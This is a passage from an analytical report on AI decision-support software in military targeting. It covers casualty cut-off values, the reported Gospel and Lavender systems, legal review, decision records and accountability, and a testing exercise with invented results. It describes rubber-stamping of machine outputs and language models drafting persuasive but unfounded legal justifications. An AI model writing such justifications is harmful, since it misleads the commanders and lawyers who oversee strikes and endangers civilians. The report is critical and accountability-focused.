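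These figures also depend on who is living in the building. If families who fled the front have moved into the cellar, the census will not include them, and every number in the table will be too low. To find out, somebody has to look for washing lines, ask a source in the town or watch the door for a day.

No further calculation will show whether 2.1 expected casualties are excessive, because the law sets no fixed ratio between civilian harm and military advantage. Destroying the shells may save many lives if the enemy is about to fire them at a crowded crossing point. But if the guns that use them left the area last week, the advantage is small and two casualties may be too many. Reasonable commanders could disagree about a close case, but none could reasonably kill thirty people to destroy a few crates of obsolete ammunition. The commander must also count damage to the flats, which the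 table omits.

The questions still apply after the attack is approved. If the pilot sees children playing against the warehouse wall, the force must suspend or cancel the attack once it is apparent that the harm would be excessive.

### When a limit becomes a permission

Armed forces have nevertheless tried to give commanders a numerical threshold for expected civilian harm. The United States used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the highest number of expected civilian deaths that a commander could accept without asking a superior. It was meant to send the hardest cases up the chain of command, not to define what was lawful. The Pentagon had dropped it from its doctrine by 2018.

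Suppose the commander in the warehouse case has a similar limit of five expected casualties. The figures for the bomb alone give 1.6 expected casualties for the small bomb at night, so the commander may approve it. The limit does not require anyone to consider whether an afternoon attack would be safer or how much military value the shells have. The commander could also approve an attack on a little-used repair shop with four expected casualties, but would need higher approval to attack a missile launcher about to fire at a city if the estimate were six.

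After approving forty strikes below a limit of five expected casualties, a staff may start to treat any strike under the limit as lawful. A hundred strikes with four expected casualties each would kill or injure about 400 people, and the headquarters might never have weighed the expected harm from any of them against the military advantage.

A limit of zero has a different effect, because every strike with any expected civilian casualty goes to a senior officer. Limits do damage mainly when commanders stop deliberating once the estimate falls below them. A headquarters that keeps a limit can prevent this by requiring written reasons for strikes below it as well as above it, including the alternatives the commander rejected.

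### Quantification and its defenders

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, sees cut-off values, casualty models, blast-radius calculations and risk matrices as part of a longer trend in which armed forces translate legal and ethical judgements into thresholds and statistical models. She argues that decision support systems reinforce this trend because they produce such figures much faster and for many more targets. Commanders then exercise less judgement of their own, and may approve attacks that an algorithm's output seems to justify but the law forbids. She warns that, at such speed and scale, this could lead to more civilian harm. She also thinks that calling these systems mere tools has led people to underestimate their influence.

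Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, is one way this could happen. An officer whose screen shows 1.6 expected casualties may raise the estimate to three after learning about the families in the cellar, but might have reached eight by counting from scratch.

Dorsey concentrates on the risks and does not compare the judgements of commanders who had software with those of commanders who did not. In the experiments described earlier, Israeli personnel distrusted machine advice, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. This is evidence that officers do not simply defer to a program, but it is weaker evidence against anchoring, because an officer can distrust an estimate and still start from it. Dorsey's argument is most convincing where orders attach consequences to the estimate, for example by setting a cut-off value, because even a sceptical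 officer then has to work with it.

Dorsey accepts that the same tools can sometimes help to protect civilians. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* develops this point, noting that the law obliges commanders to decide on the basis of information from all available sources and that software can collect and analyse more of it in the time they have. In the warehouse case, staff working by hand might compare two possible hours of attack, while a program that compares 24 may find one when the flats are almost empty.

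This may even create a duty to use the software. The Völkerrechtsblog article cites the Yugoslavia tribunal's report on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, which states that commanders must ensure their forces use available technical means to identify targets properly. If a headquarters has a program that compares old and new images in ten seconds, the check is feasible for thousands of buildings. A commander who does not use the program will find it hard to claim that the staff did everything feasible.

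That conclusion is an inference from the general rule. It applies only to tools that a force has and can use in time, so it does not oblige every army to buy the best program on the market. An unreliable tool also adds little to verification, and the article argues that the duty to verify covers the software's reliability as well as the target. The ICRC adds that a single system's output alone is unlikely to be enough for a legal assessment, such as whether an object is a military objective.

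Both arguments can be right because they concern different uses of an estimate. An estimate is valuable for comparing ways to attack, where a lower figure is plainly better, but it becomes dangerous when a staff treats it as settling whether an attack is proportionate.

### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel's war in Gaza is the most disputed case. Israel's Gospel system (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other fixed objects as targets. Trabucco and Larsen describe it as the last of three linked programs. Alchemist and Fire Factory analyse and classify data, and the Gospel combines their results with other sources, including social media. Staff in a "targeting room" then consider each recommendation. They include a legal adviser, an intelligence officer, an operations officer, a munitions expert and, for air attacks, an air force engineer.

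According to Trabucco and Larsen, the Gospel can produce 200 targets in ten days, or 20 a day, which would take 25 to 30 analysts 200 days. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that it had produced 100 new targets a day during the 2021 operation in Gaza. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (OPB, 2023) reported that Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza by mid-December 2023. Even at 100 a day, the Gospel would have produced fewer than 7,000 in the ten weeks since 7 October. If these figures are roughly right, most of the targets came from earlier lists, other systems or people. The military told reporters that the Gospel helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. Critics called this unproven.

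Six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that the Lavender program marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. A tracking system called Where's Daddy? then followed those people. The Conversation says the system reportedly alerted the military when they returned home, often to their families.

According to Fortune (2024), the officers said Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 and that about 90 percent of its identifications were right. At one point it marked as many as 37,000 people. If one in ten of them were wrongly identified, the list would have included 3,700 people whom even the military did not consider militants. A commander who wants more targets can get them by lowering the score at which a person counts as a militant.

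Longreads (2024), which excerpts the original investigation, reports that early in the war officers could adopt Lavender's lists without having to examine the raw intelligence. Checking 37,000 names would take about 206 hours at the 20 seconds per name described earlier. At 15 minutes per name, it would take 9,250 hours, or 37 days for 28 people each reviewing for nine hours a day. An army willing to attack fewer people in the first month could therefore have checked the names thoroughly.

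The accounts also describe how many civilian deaths the army allowed for each target. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted killing up to 15 or 20 civilians for every junior militant Lavender marked. Before the war it had allowed none for low-ranking targets, according to a copy of the investigation in the AI Incident Database. On several occasions the army approved killing more than 100 civilians to kill a battalion or brigade commander. Dawn reports that one officer told the magazines the military knew it would kill over 100 civilians in the 2 December 2023 strike on Wisam Farhat, a Hamas battalion commander.

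#### How strong the evidence is

The officers are unnamed, and Fortune said it could not verify their claims. The magazines shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian before publication, so both versions come from the same witnesses. Only two of them reported the rule of 15 or 20. The Guardian's report cites UN data showing that 312 families lost more than ten members in the first month. These losses are consistent with attacks on family homes, but they do not show how the army chose its targets.

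In its reply to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers may attack. It said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that commanders assess military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target individually, which is incompatible with a fixed allowance for a whole class of people. The IDF did not mention scores or a cut-off in its reply.

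The IDF's denial concerns programs that identify people and does not rule out a program that recommends buildings. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF does not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The IDF also sets out its directives, while the officers describe what they say happened. Soldiers can ignore a sound directive, but if the officers are right about the allowances, their superiors had replaced the directive.

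Later evidence is mixed. Dorsey cites a New York Times report from December 2024 that Israel had loosened its rules for bombing Hamas fighters and that this had led to many more civilian deaths, which supports what the first accounts said about the rules. Trabucco and Larsen, writing in 2025, describe a stricter procedure, in which the chief of staff or his deputy must approve any attack on an individual. Neither man could have studied thousands of junior militants individually, so either the procedure did not apply to junior militants or the approvals covered whole groups. Trabucco and Larsen also conclude that a 20-second check is unlikely to satisfy the demand for human judgement. The 2026 experiments on Israeli personnel make habitual rubber-stamping less plausible, but they are weak evidence about officers whom a superior has ordered to hurry.

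#### The software and the rules

Debates about Lavender often mix errors in the program with commanders' decisions about how to use it. In one example of a program error, from GZERO Media's *Israel's Lavender*, the training data reportedly included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom one officer did not consider militants. A program trained on such examples may mark civilian officials as militants.

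| Reported problem | Where it comes from | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Civil servants among the examples of militants | The training data | New labels, then retraining |
| One identification in ten wrong | The program's accuracy, and the decision to accept it | Better data, and a check of each name |
| A list that grows when the cut-off falls | Whoever sets the cut-off | A fixed cut-off, which a lawyer has reviewed |
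| Checks of 20 seconds | Commanders' rules | More time for each name |
| Attacks on people at home | Commanders' choice of time and place | Attacks elsewhere where feasible |
| A fixed allowance of 15 or 20 civilians | Commanders' rules | A separate assessment of each strike |

Even without errors, Lavender would have solved only the first two problems. If every person on the list had been a junior militant, the reported allowance would still have permitted 20 civilian deaths for each of them, whatever that person did in the war. The law may allow an attack on a member of an armed group at home, but the commander must weigh the family's presence in the proportionality assessment and, under the duty of precautions, consider another time or place. A tracking program could just as well help the commander meet that duty by alerting the staff when the person has left the house.

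### Legal review before the software enters service

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. States do not agree on whether the article covers decision support systems, which do not fire weapons themselves.

Trabucco and Larsen discuss the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska's four criteria for deciding which systems need a review. They are whether the system could make it harder to comply with the law, whether it is integral to military decisions, whether it produces intelligence that people can act on, and whether it can contribute to harm on the battlefield and its makers intend it to. The program that ranks attacks on the warehouse meets all four. A map that only displays the town's streets probably fails the third, since Klonowska distinguishes presenting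 information from recommending what to do with it.

Trabucco and Larsen reply that armed forces already test new systems extensively when they buy them, and that this process can address many of her concerns. They suggest adding a legal review designed for software that is not a weapon. This may be the more practical approach, because procurement officials see every system and do not have to decide what counts as a "means of warfare".

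Technical tests alone would not be enough, as the Lavender accounts show. Suppose a program matches analysts' labels for 90 percent of the 1,000 people in a test. If the analysts wrongly labelled ministry employees as militants, the test counts the program as correct when it repeats the mistake. Only someone who knows the law will ask whether soldiers may attack the people the label describes. The reviewer should therefore examine the categories, cut-off scores and intended use along with the error rates, and do so again when any of them changes.

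A review of this kind covers the system in general. Commanders cannot use it to approve Friday's attack on the warehouse, and it does not protect against a casualty allowance they introduce later.

### When software drafts the justification

A language model can write a legal justification in a few seconds for attacking a warehouse reported to hold guns. The draft will probably cite the right rules, describe the warehouse as a military objective and call the expected civilian harm "not excessive". It would read much the same if the guns had been removed a week ago, because the model has only the facts in the target file.

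The ICRC wants users to be able to understand and challenge a system's output, check it against another source and have enough time to deliberate. To do this, a legal adviser needs to start with the drone video and its date, any report that contradicts it, and the source of the figure of nine people in the flats. The adviser also needs to know what the casualty estimate leaves out, such as the shells and the cellar. Trabucco and Larsen recommend that commanders be told how a system was trained and tested and what risks it carries, and the commanders' lawyers need the same information.

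The draft should list the alternatives the staff considered and the reason for rejecting each. "Not feasible" is too vague. An intelligence officer can confirm or dispute a specific reason, such as "The enemy will move the shells before Friday afternoon."

The commander should write the passage on military advantage, because that advantage depends on the purpose of the operation and on how much the commander needs these shells destroyed. If the model writes it instead, the adviser will be reviewing a reason that nobody held when the staff chose the target.

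As a test, the adviser can ask the model to argue from the same file that the attack would be unlawful. If the second draft is as persuasive as the first, their persuasiveness is no guide to whether the attack is lawful, and the adviser should review the video again and reconsider the people in the cellar.

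## Recording decisions and establishing responsibility

After a strike kills people it should not have killed, investigators have to find out why the commander approved it. They may start months later, when many of the staff have moved to other posts and the supplier has updated the software. A decision is traceable if someone who was not there can still establish who decided what, on what information and why. The decision may still be a bad one, but others can discover that and see who should answer for it.

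### Logs, explanations and decision records

A headquarters can easily mistake the large amount of data its digital systems save for a full account of its decisions. Much of this data is in system logs, which list events and their times. A log might show that an analyst opened the file on a warehouse at 11:38 and closed it at noon. An explanation describes why the software gave its output. Some image-recognition tools, for example, highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the result. A decision record gives a person's reasons for acting. The analyst might write that the warehouse is an ammunition store because a drone filmed soldiers unloading shells there.

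Nobody can tell from the log alone whether the analyst spent those 22 minutes studying the video or doing something else. The explanation may be correct but irrelevant to the decision, since the analyst may have ignored the highlighted roof and relied on the video. An explanation from a language model may also leave out what influenced the model's answer, as noted earlier.

Decision records have a different weakness, because people write them knowing that a superior or a court may read them. An officer can write "examined all imagery" after opening the file for 20 seconds, and only the log would show how long it was open. An investigator therefore needs all three kinds of evidence, and often learns most from the discrepancies between them.

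### A record of one strike

In the earlier example, a commander planned to bomb an ammunition store 35 metres from a block of flats. Suppose the attack goes ahead on Friday afternoon with the small bomb, and the staff keep the record below. Several entries follow procedures recommended in a 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website. Before a strike, the operator would state aloud the model, its confidence score and the origin of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each one. The unit would keep a written record for review after the strike.

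| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data sources and dates | Drone video of soldiers unloading crates, Tuesday; drone video of guards at the doors, Friday 10:30; phone signals, Monday to Thursday; census, four years old |
| Software and settings | Casualty estimator, version 4.2; secondary explosions on; people in cellars off (the supplier's default) |
| Output and uncertainty shown | Nine people in the flats; 2.1 expected casualties (0.5 if the shells do not explode, 4.5 if they do) |
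| Alternatives | Large bomb at 14:00: 3.4 expected casualties. Small bomb at 22:00: 7.1. Attack on the lorries that collect the shells: no aircraft free |
| Reviewers and time | Analyst A, 22 minutes; analyst B, 15 minutes, without seeing A's answer |
| Dissent | Analyst B, 12:05: people carried bedding into the cellar on Thursday; requests a two-hour watch. Commander, 12:20: no, another unit needs the drone |
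| Legal advice | 12:40: lawful target; expected harm not excessive if the number of people present is right |
| Authority | Brigade commander, under the division's order of Monday |
| Approval | Commander, 13:10: attack at 14:00, because enemy guns will use these shells against the river crossing from about 20:00 |
| Outcome | Bomb hits at 14:02 and the shells explode; 11 people dead or seriously injured, four in the flats and seven in the cellar (site visit, Sunday) |

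An investigator would start at the lowest level, with the staff's estimate of 2.1 casualties. The attack caused 11. The estimate was an average of two very different cases, and in the case where the shells exploded, the staff expected 4.5 casualties. The four casualties in the flats are close to that figure. The other seven were in the cellar, which the estimate left out.

The approval's deadline was 20:00, six hours after the attack. The legal adviser had accepted the expected harm only if the number of people was right. Analyst B had questioned that number, and the commander had read the objection by 12:20. A two-hour watch starting then would have ended at 14:20. Waiting until evening would have endangered more residents as they came home, but waiting 20 minutes probably would not. The commander refused the watch because another unit needed the drone, so the investigator should check the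 drone's flight log to see what it did during those two hours. The investigator should also ask the adviser, whose advice does not mention the cellar, whether anyone passed on the warning.

The estimate was too low because it left out people in cellars. Version 4.2 could count them, but the supplier had switched this function off by default and the staff had left it off. The software therefore contributed to the error. But the commander had a specific warning and time to check it, so the inquiry would probably concentrate on the refusal.

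### Two missing fields

If the record had no dissent field, the commander would seem to have relied in good faith on a low estimate. The investigator could not establish from the file that anyone had given a warning, when the commander read it or why the commander rejected it. Analyst B could still testify, but months later the investigator might have to weigh one officer's memory against another's.

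If the record also lacks the software version and settings, the investigator can see that the estimate omitted the people in the cellar, but not whether the program was unable to count them or somebody had left the function off. The supplier and the staff could then blame each other. Running the program again might make matters worse, because if the current version counts people in cellars by default, it will produce a higher figure, and the investigator may suspect the staff of altering the original.

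With both fields missing, the inquiry would probably blame an old census and recommend a new one. A new census would be useful, but the next commander who receives such a warning could still refuse the check.

### Software that changes

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for suppliers' latest models to be available within 30 days of their public release, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available on its top-secret government cloud. Faster updates can correct errors sooner, but an inquiry that opens four months after a strike may find a model several versions newer than the one the staff used. The Cove suggests that Australia require a new legal review whenever someone updates, retrains or replaces the model in a decision support system. The staff could archive the old version with its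 settings and test results during each review.

The same version of a language model may answer the same request differently each time, because language models usually choose among likely words partly at random. If a model recommends an attack in eight runs out of ten, an investigator who runs it once has a one in five chance of getting a different answer, which would not prove that the staff had lied. Running it 100 times would show how stable the recommendation is, but only a saved copy can show what the commander read. The staff should therefore save the request, any documents the model retrieved and the exact text on the screen.

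Suppliers hold other evidence, such as training data and hidden instructions, and often treat it as a trade secret. They may also know little about how customers use their products. Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg he did not know whether or how the company's software had helped select targets in Iran. He also said of the Minab strike that "a human made that final call, not Claude". That may be true, but it does not establish what the software had shown that person.

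A contract should therefore require the supplier to preserve each version of the model and give investigators access to it, under secrecy rules where necessary. This duty should continue after the contract ends. Following the Pentagon's order to remove Anthropic's products, for example, an inquiry could need a model that the headquarters no longer has.

### Messages, memories and secrets

Staffs do much of their work in chats, where an important objection may appear among routine messages. In March 2025, Hegseth used the commercial messaging application Signal to send details of strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen to a group with 19 members. The Pentagon's Office of Inspector General later asked for his messages but received only a partial copy because the application had automatically deleted the rest (DoD OIG, 2025). The investigators had to rely partly on a transcript in The Atlantic, and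 they could reconstruct the chat largely because somebody had mistakenly added a journalist to the group.

*Pentagon Inspector General Report Not 'Total Exoneration' for Hegseth* (2025) points out that federal law and Pentagon policy required Hegseth to keep the conversations as official records, and that the inspector general criticised him for failing to do so. Hegseth claimed "total exoneration", and according to Law&Crime, a Pentagon lawyer replied that Hegseth's work and travel after the strikes had prevented him from saving all the messages. This is a good argument for saving messages automatically. A headquarters can also require staff to copy any objection, condition or approval from a chat into the target file.

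Hegseth declined an interview and sent the investigators a written statement on 25 July, more than four months after the strikes. Such statements can fill gaps, but people remember events in the light of what happened next. In the warehouse case, a commander who now knows about the seven people in the cellar might sincerely remember worrying about them. Staff should be able to add to a record later but not overwrite it, and the system should mark each addition with its author and time. The investigators in the Signal case could check the chat against an email that Central Command's commander sent the night before the strikes. The email was much better evidence of what Hegseth knew than his statement or anyone's memory.

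Secrecy also makes it harder to establish responsibility. In February 2026, the DoD OIG issued an advisory urging the Pentagon to standardise its targeting terms, but the advisory is secret and has no redacted version. Outsiders can learn that the terms are a problem but not how serious it is. An armed force has good reason to hide a source in an enemy headquarters, but much less reason to hide how long a reviewer spent on a file. If staff keep these details separate when they write the record, officials can later release the review time without exposing the source. Secrecy between allies can also keep a commander from learning where a partner's data came from, in which case staff should record what the partner withheld.

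Writing reasons for 1,000 nominations a day, at six minutes each, would take 100 hours, on top of the 250 hours required for 15-minute reviews. Software can fill in the versions, sources, times and outputs, which might reduce the writing to two minutes each, or about 33 hours a day. A rejected nomination may need only a sentence, but an attack beside a block of flats needs the full record. A language model should not write the reasons, or the passage on military advantage in a legal justification. Stock phrases are nearly as bad, because 200 approvals that all contain the words "harm not excessive" are poor evidence that anyone weighed the harm.

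### Official requirements and practice

On 21 February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, and reaffirmed them in 2021. The "traceable" principle requires that relevant personnel have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology and how engineers developed it. It also calls for auditable methods, data sources and documentation.

The principle would help the investigator of the warehouse strike find out what version 4.2 could do. It would help less with the commander's refusal, because it concerns the technology and does not require anyone to record why they acted on its output.

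The principle's standing is also uncertain. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy orders the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it, R Street Institute's *Tech leader* reports. Defense One (2026) writes that the strategy lists "responsible AI" among the "blockers" to eliminate. Officers therefore have less reason to put effort into a rule that their superiors describe as an obstacle, even though the strategy does not repeal it. At the UN, as described earlier, states deleted traceability from their September 2026 text on autonomous weapons. Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 requires lawfulness and proportionate controls, but according to The Cove, nobody has yet turned it into a standard for a commander with 90 seconds to decide.

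Record-keeping was already weak before the 2026 strategy. In 2021 the inspector general found that Central Command and its subordinate commands had generally followed procedures for strikes but kept incomplete records on civilian casualties. According to a later review (DoD OIG, 2026), Central Command therefore could not prove that its subordinates had complied with policy, or draw proper lessons from what had happened. The Minab record had a similar weakness, if reports are right that an analyst's doubts stayed in an unconnected tool.

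### Who answers in law

An investigator who has established the facts still has to ask who is legally responsible. The law distinguishes three kinds of responsibility, which require different knowledge and control:

| Kind | Who answers | Knowledge | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state, which may owe compensation | No general requirement of intent, though a particular rule may depend on what its forces knew or could have found out | Members of its armed forces acted, even if they exceeded their orders |
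| Individual criminal liability | A person who ordered, carried out or assisted a crime | Usually intent and knowledge; some courts accept recklessness | A personal part in the crime |
| Command responsibility | A superior whose subordinates committed a crime | The superior knew, or had information or duties that should have led to knowledge | The real ability to prevent or punish the crime |

The state may be responsible for the warehouse strike if a two-hour watch was feasible, because the law requires feasible precautions. Establishing the state's responsibility does not require proof that the commander meant to harm the families.

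Convicting the commander would be much harder. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, launching a disproportionate attack is a crime if the attacker knows the civilian harm will be "clearly excessive". The commander knew people might be in the cellar, but perhaps not how many, and expected the shells to kill soldiers or civilians at the crossing that evening. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians, so a court that followed it might give more weight to an ignored warning. The United States and Israel have not joined the Rome Statute, though their soldiers can face trial under national law.

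Command responsibility has a narrower meaning in criminal law than in everyday military speech, where commanders answer for everything their units do. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, which The Cove cites as the legal basis for its proposals, require commanders to prevent and report breaches by people under their control. Under Article 86, superiors are responsible if they did not take all feasible measures within their power when they knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach. The Rome Statute uses a somewhat stricter test for military commanders, who are liable if they "should have known".

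A program is not a subordinate in this sense and cannot commit a crime. If software wrongly labels a clinic as a barracks and everyone honestly believes it, there may be no crime for which a superior could be liable under this rule. But if an analyst commits a crime by deliberately listing civilian homes as militant bases, and a general receives complaints about it but does nothing, the general could be liable even without having approved any attack. A dated complaint in the files would be central evidence.

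### Whether software creates a responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed if a sufficiently autonomous weapon committed a war crime, because the programmers could not predict what it would do, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Khyati Singh raises a similar worry about decision-support software in *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). She imagines a program that mistakes a hospital for a command centre. The commander accepts a score close to 100 percent under time pressure, the analyst cannot see the data behind it, and the programmer wrote the software long before the operation and did not know about it.

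The usual reply is that people chose to use the program. Someone decided to buy it, someone set the score at which it would recommend an attack, and the commander relied on it although better evidence may have been available. These people can be held responsible for those choices even if none of them could have predicted the specific mistake. Similarly, a commander who sends an untrained platoon into a crowded town cannot avoid blame by showing that nobody could have predicted which soldier would panic.

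The reply is persuasive when one person has the power to choose the system and a fair chance to learn its faults. It is weaker for the officer in an account on The Cove, who receives a strike recommendation from an ally's model with a confidence of 0.94. The officer has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, the legal adviser has 30 seconds to advise, and neither has met the people who built the intelligence picture. The officer did not choose the software and cannot fully audit it. Much of the responsibility should then lie with the superiors who accepted the ally's system and the governments that allowed its use, though this does not establish that any of them understood it well enough to meet the tracing condition.

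Part of the supposed responsibility gap is missing evidence, which a good decision record can supply. Another part comes from criminal law, which usually does not punish an honest mistake even when an investigator knows who made it. Human staffs made fatal mistakes of this kind long before software advised them. Armed forces can still dismiss a careless officer or prosecute a neglect of duty, and the state can pay compensation. If everyone took reasonable care and the program failed in a way nobody could have discovered, there may be no one to blame, as with an undetectable fault in a bomb. But this excuse gets weaker each time the program fails, because commanders who keep using the program have been warned.

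### Operators who could not have prevented the failure

When responsibility is unclear, institutions may blame whoever was closest to the strike. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the system and its owners, even though the operator had little control over what the system did.

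Singh, writing about targeting, shares Amoroso and colleagues' doubt that an operator without time or information has real control, but she adds that the operator still carries the legal burden of the result. States and superiors can also be responsible, so her claim that the law places the whole burden on the final operator goes too far. It better describes what happens when an inquiry looks only at the last signature. In September 2026, witnesses similarly warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

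A record can protect operators if it includes the conditions in which they worked. For each review, the system could save the number of nominations waiting, the time available and the name of the person who set the pace. Suppose an analyst approves a wrong target after 20 seconds. The inquiry should start with the analyst if the queue was empty and the analyst did not bother to open the image, but with the analyst's colonel if the colonel had ordered 1,500 reviews in a single shift.

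Data on review times could also be used to punish slow reviewers. If a headquarters penalises an analyst for taking 15 minutes, reviewers will soon record very short review times. The headquarters should therefore tell reviewers who can see those times and for what purpose, and keep the times out of performance ratings.

### The inspector general's review of civilian-harm institutions

The people who conduct a strike usually cannot investigate its results alone. Others have to receive reports of civilian deaths, compare them with records of attacks and, where possible, speak to witnesses. In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to build a system for this work, with 11 objectives and 133 actions to complete by the end of September 2025. It set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to support the commands and created cells to assess reports of harm. It also began work on a shared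 data platform.

DoD OIG's May 2026 review found that the Pentagon had not fully met any of the 11 objectives by the deadline. The Joint Staff disagreed, claiming that one was complete by December 2024. The Pentagon had made considerable progress before the policy changed. According to the review's main finding, seven objectives were mostly complete and four partly complete in February 2025, though an appendix gives the numbers as six and five. That month, senior officials proposed eliminating or greatly reducing the centre. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but the steering committee had stopped meeting, many staff had left, and the Army had stopped paying for the data platform.

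The platform was supposed to let every command store reports of harm and the lessons from them in the same way. But the Joint Staff had not set minimum standards for assessing harm, such as a list of questions to answer and sources to consult. Two commands investigating similar strikes could therefore ask different questions and reach different conclusions. The Joint Staff had also not set common levels of certainty for identifying a target, so "high confidence" may mean different things in different commands' files. The Joint Staff replied to these findings that the plan had only asked it to standardise terminology.

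Federal law requires a policy with uniform processes for recording data and investigating allegations. The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon "may not comply" with that policy. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, replied that it had appointed the official whom the law requires and that the centre still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance. The inspector general answered that the official must also oversee the policy, and left the recommendation open. Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that when members of Congress accused the Army of breaking the law, its secretary, Dan Driscoll, attributed some of the disruption to restructuring.

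Others think the review was too mild. An article in Just Security, which draws on research by the advocacy group CIVIC, says the review reveals that the Pentagon is violating federal law. It also reports concerns about the inspector general's political independence. The centre's former head of harm assessments told The Intercept (2026) that the review was a "whitewash". But the reviewers collected their evidence between October 2024 and September 2025, before the war with Iran, so they could not have shown whether the cuts contributed to the Minab strike.

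The Intercept also reports that the top US commander in that war said his forces had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, and it links this to the abandoned platform. The link is plausible but incomplete. A database can match a reported date and place with a strike, but people still have to establish who died. The inspector general also found that the platform was unusable when users tested it, although the main finding describes it as on track for October 2025. Funding alone might not have made it ready in time for the war.

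Staff may matter more. Fadel and Bowman (2026) report in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* that the number of civilian protection specialists fell from more than 150 to about two dozen. Commanders had unanimously opposed the cuts when the Pentagon polled them. A proposal would raise the number to about 70, but Hegseth had not signed it by the end of August. By then, scores of incidents from the Iran war deserved at least an initial review. Many of them involved Israeli strikes, which Israel would review itself.

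Southern Command, which runs US operations in Latin America, no longer had any way to receive reports of civilian casualties, according to Al Jazeera (2026), citing The Intercept. The DoD OIG is separately examining whether targeting in that region followed the six-phase cycle. Its reviewers can check whether staff vetted and approved the targets, but strike files alone may not show who was killed. The Pentagon officially counted 153 civilian deaths in 2025, excluding everyone killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026).

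In the warehouse example, the staff learned about the seven people in the cellar because somebody visited the site on Sunday. Without that visit, the outcome field might have contained only what a drone could see, a destroyed ammunition store, and nobody would have had a reason to reopen the file.

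## Training and testing people and systems together

A headquarters can test its staff on problems to which the organisers already know the answers, using the software the staff would use in war. These tests can reveal many of the same weaknesses that investigators find after a strike has gone wrong and people have died.

### Why a test of the software is not enough

Suppose two headquarters buy a program that identifies 98 percent of vehicles correctly. The first uses the independent review described earlier, while the second gives reviewers 20 seconds to confirm the program's label. The program makes the same mistakes at both, but many more of them will reach the commander at the second. The supplier's figure is accurate but does not measure this difference.

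Adding a person does not guarantee better results either. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) cites research in which people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone. A trial should therefore include some cases that reviewers judge without the program. If they make fewer serious mistakes that way, the commander should leave the program off for that task.

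In *Trust But Verify*, Perry compares language models for military use by their scores on benchmarks for qualities such as truthfulness and robustness. He finds that no model is perfect, but some suit a given mission better than others. Such scores can help a buyer choose a model, but the benchmarks test it without its users.

The US Department of Defense (DoD, 2024) issued a manual on testing AI-enabled systems under operational conditions. The department's guidebook for earlier stages of development, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (DoD, 2025), calls it critical to test how people and machines work together and whether users' trust matches the system's reliability.

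### An exercise with planted errors

Six reviewers each spend nine hours a day on nominations, or 54 hours in total. They receive 200 nominations on the first day, which allows about 16 minutes for each, and 800 on the second, which allows about four. Both days include 40 ordinary errors, such as decoys and wrong coordinates, and 20 protected sites, such as schools and clinics described as military in the files. The organisers have verified that the other nominations are sound. The exercise runs on a network with no connection to real weapons.

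The organisers also create problems during the day. Ten times, they report that civilians have arrived at an approved target ten minutes before the simulated attack. The order to stop must reach the crew within eight minutes. They cut the link to the image archive for an hour, and the staff must either use another source or hold the nominations that depend on the archive. Later they replay yesterday's drone video with today's date, which is harder to notice than the lost link because nothing on the screen looks broken.

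Afterwards, an officer from outside the headquarters takes 20 files, including those for every protected site the staff approved. The officer tries to reconstruct each decision from the records alone, and observers' notes show whether each reconstruction is right.

The commander sets the pass criteria before the exercise. The results here are invented:

| Measure | To pass | Normal tempo | Wartime tempo |
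|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors rejected | At least 32 of 40 | 36 | 33 |
| Protected sites rejected | All 20 | 20 | 12 |
| Sound nominations wrongly rejected | At most 5 percent | 6 of 140 | 22 of 740 |
| Attacks stopped in time | All 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Approvals during the link failure that needed the missing images | None | 0 | 4 |
| Approvals based on the old video after the first 15 minutes | None | 0 | 9 |
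| Files the outside officer could reconstruct | At least 19 of 20 | 20 | 14 |
| Nominations judged correctly overall | No criterion | 95.0 percent | 95.4 percent |

The staff pass at normal tempo and fail badly at wartime tempo, yet their overall accuracy rises slightly. This is because the longer list contains a larger share of sound nominations, which the staff get right by approving them. Someone who approved all 800 nominations without reviewing any would score 92.5 percent. The eight schools and clinics that the staff approved make up only 1 percent of the list.

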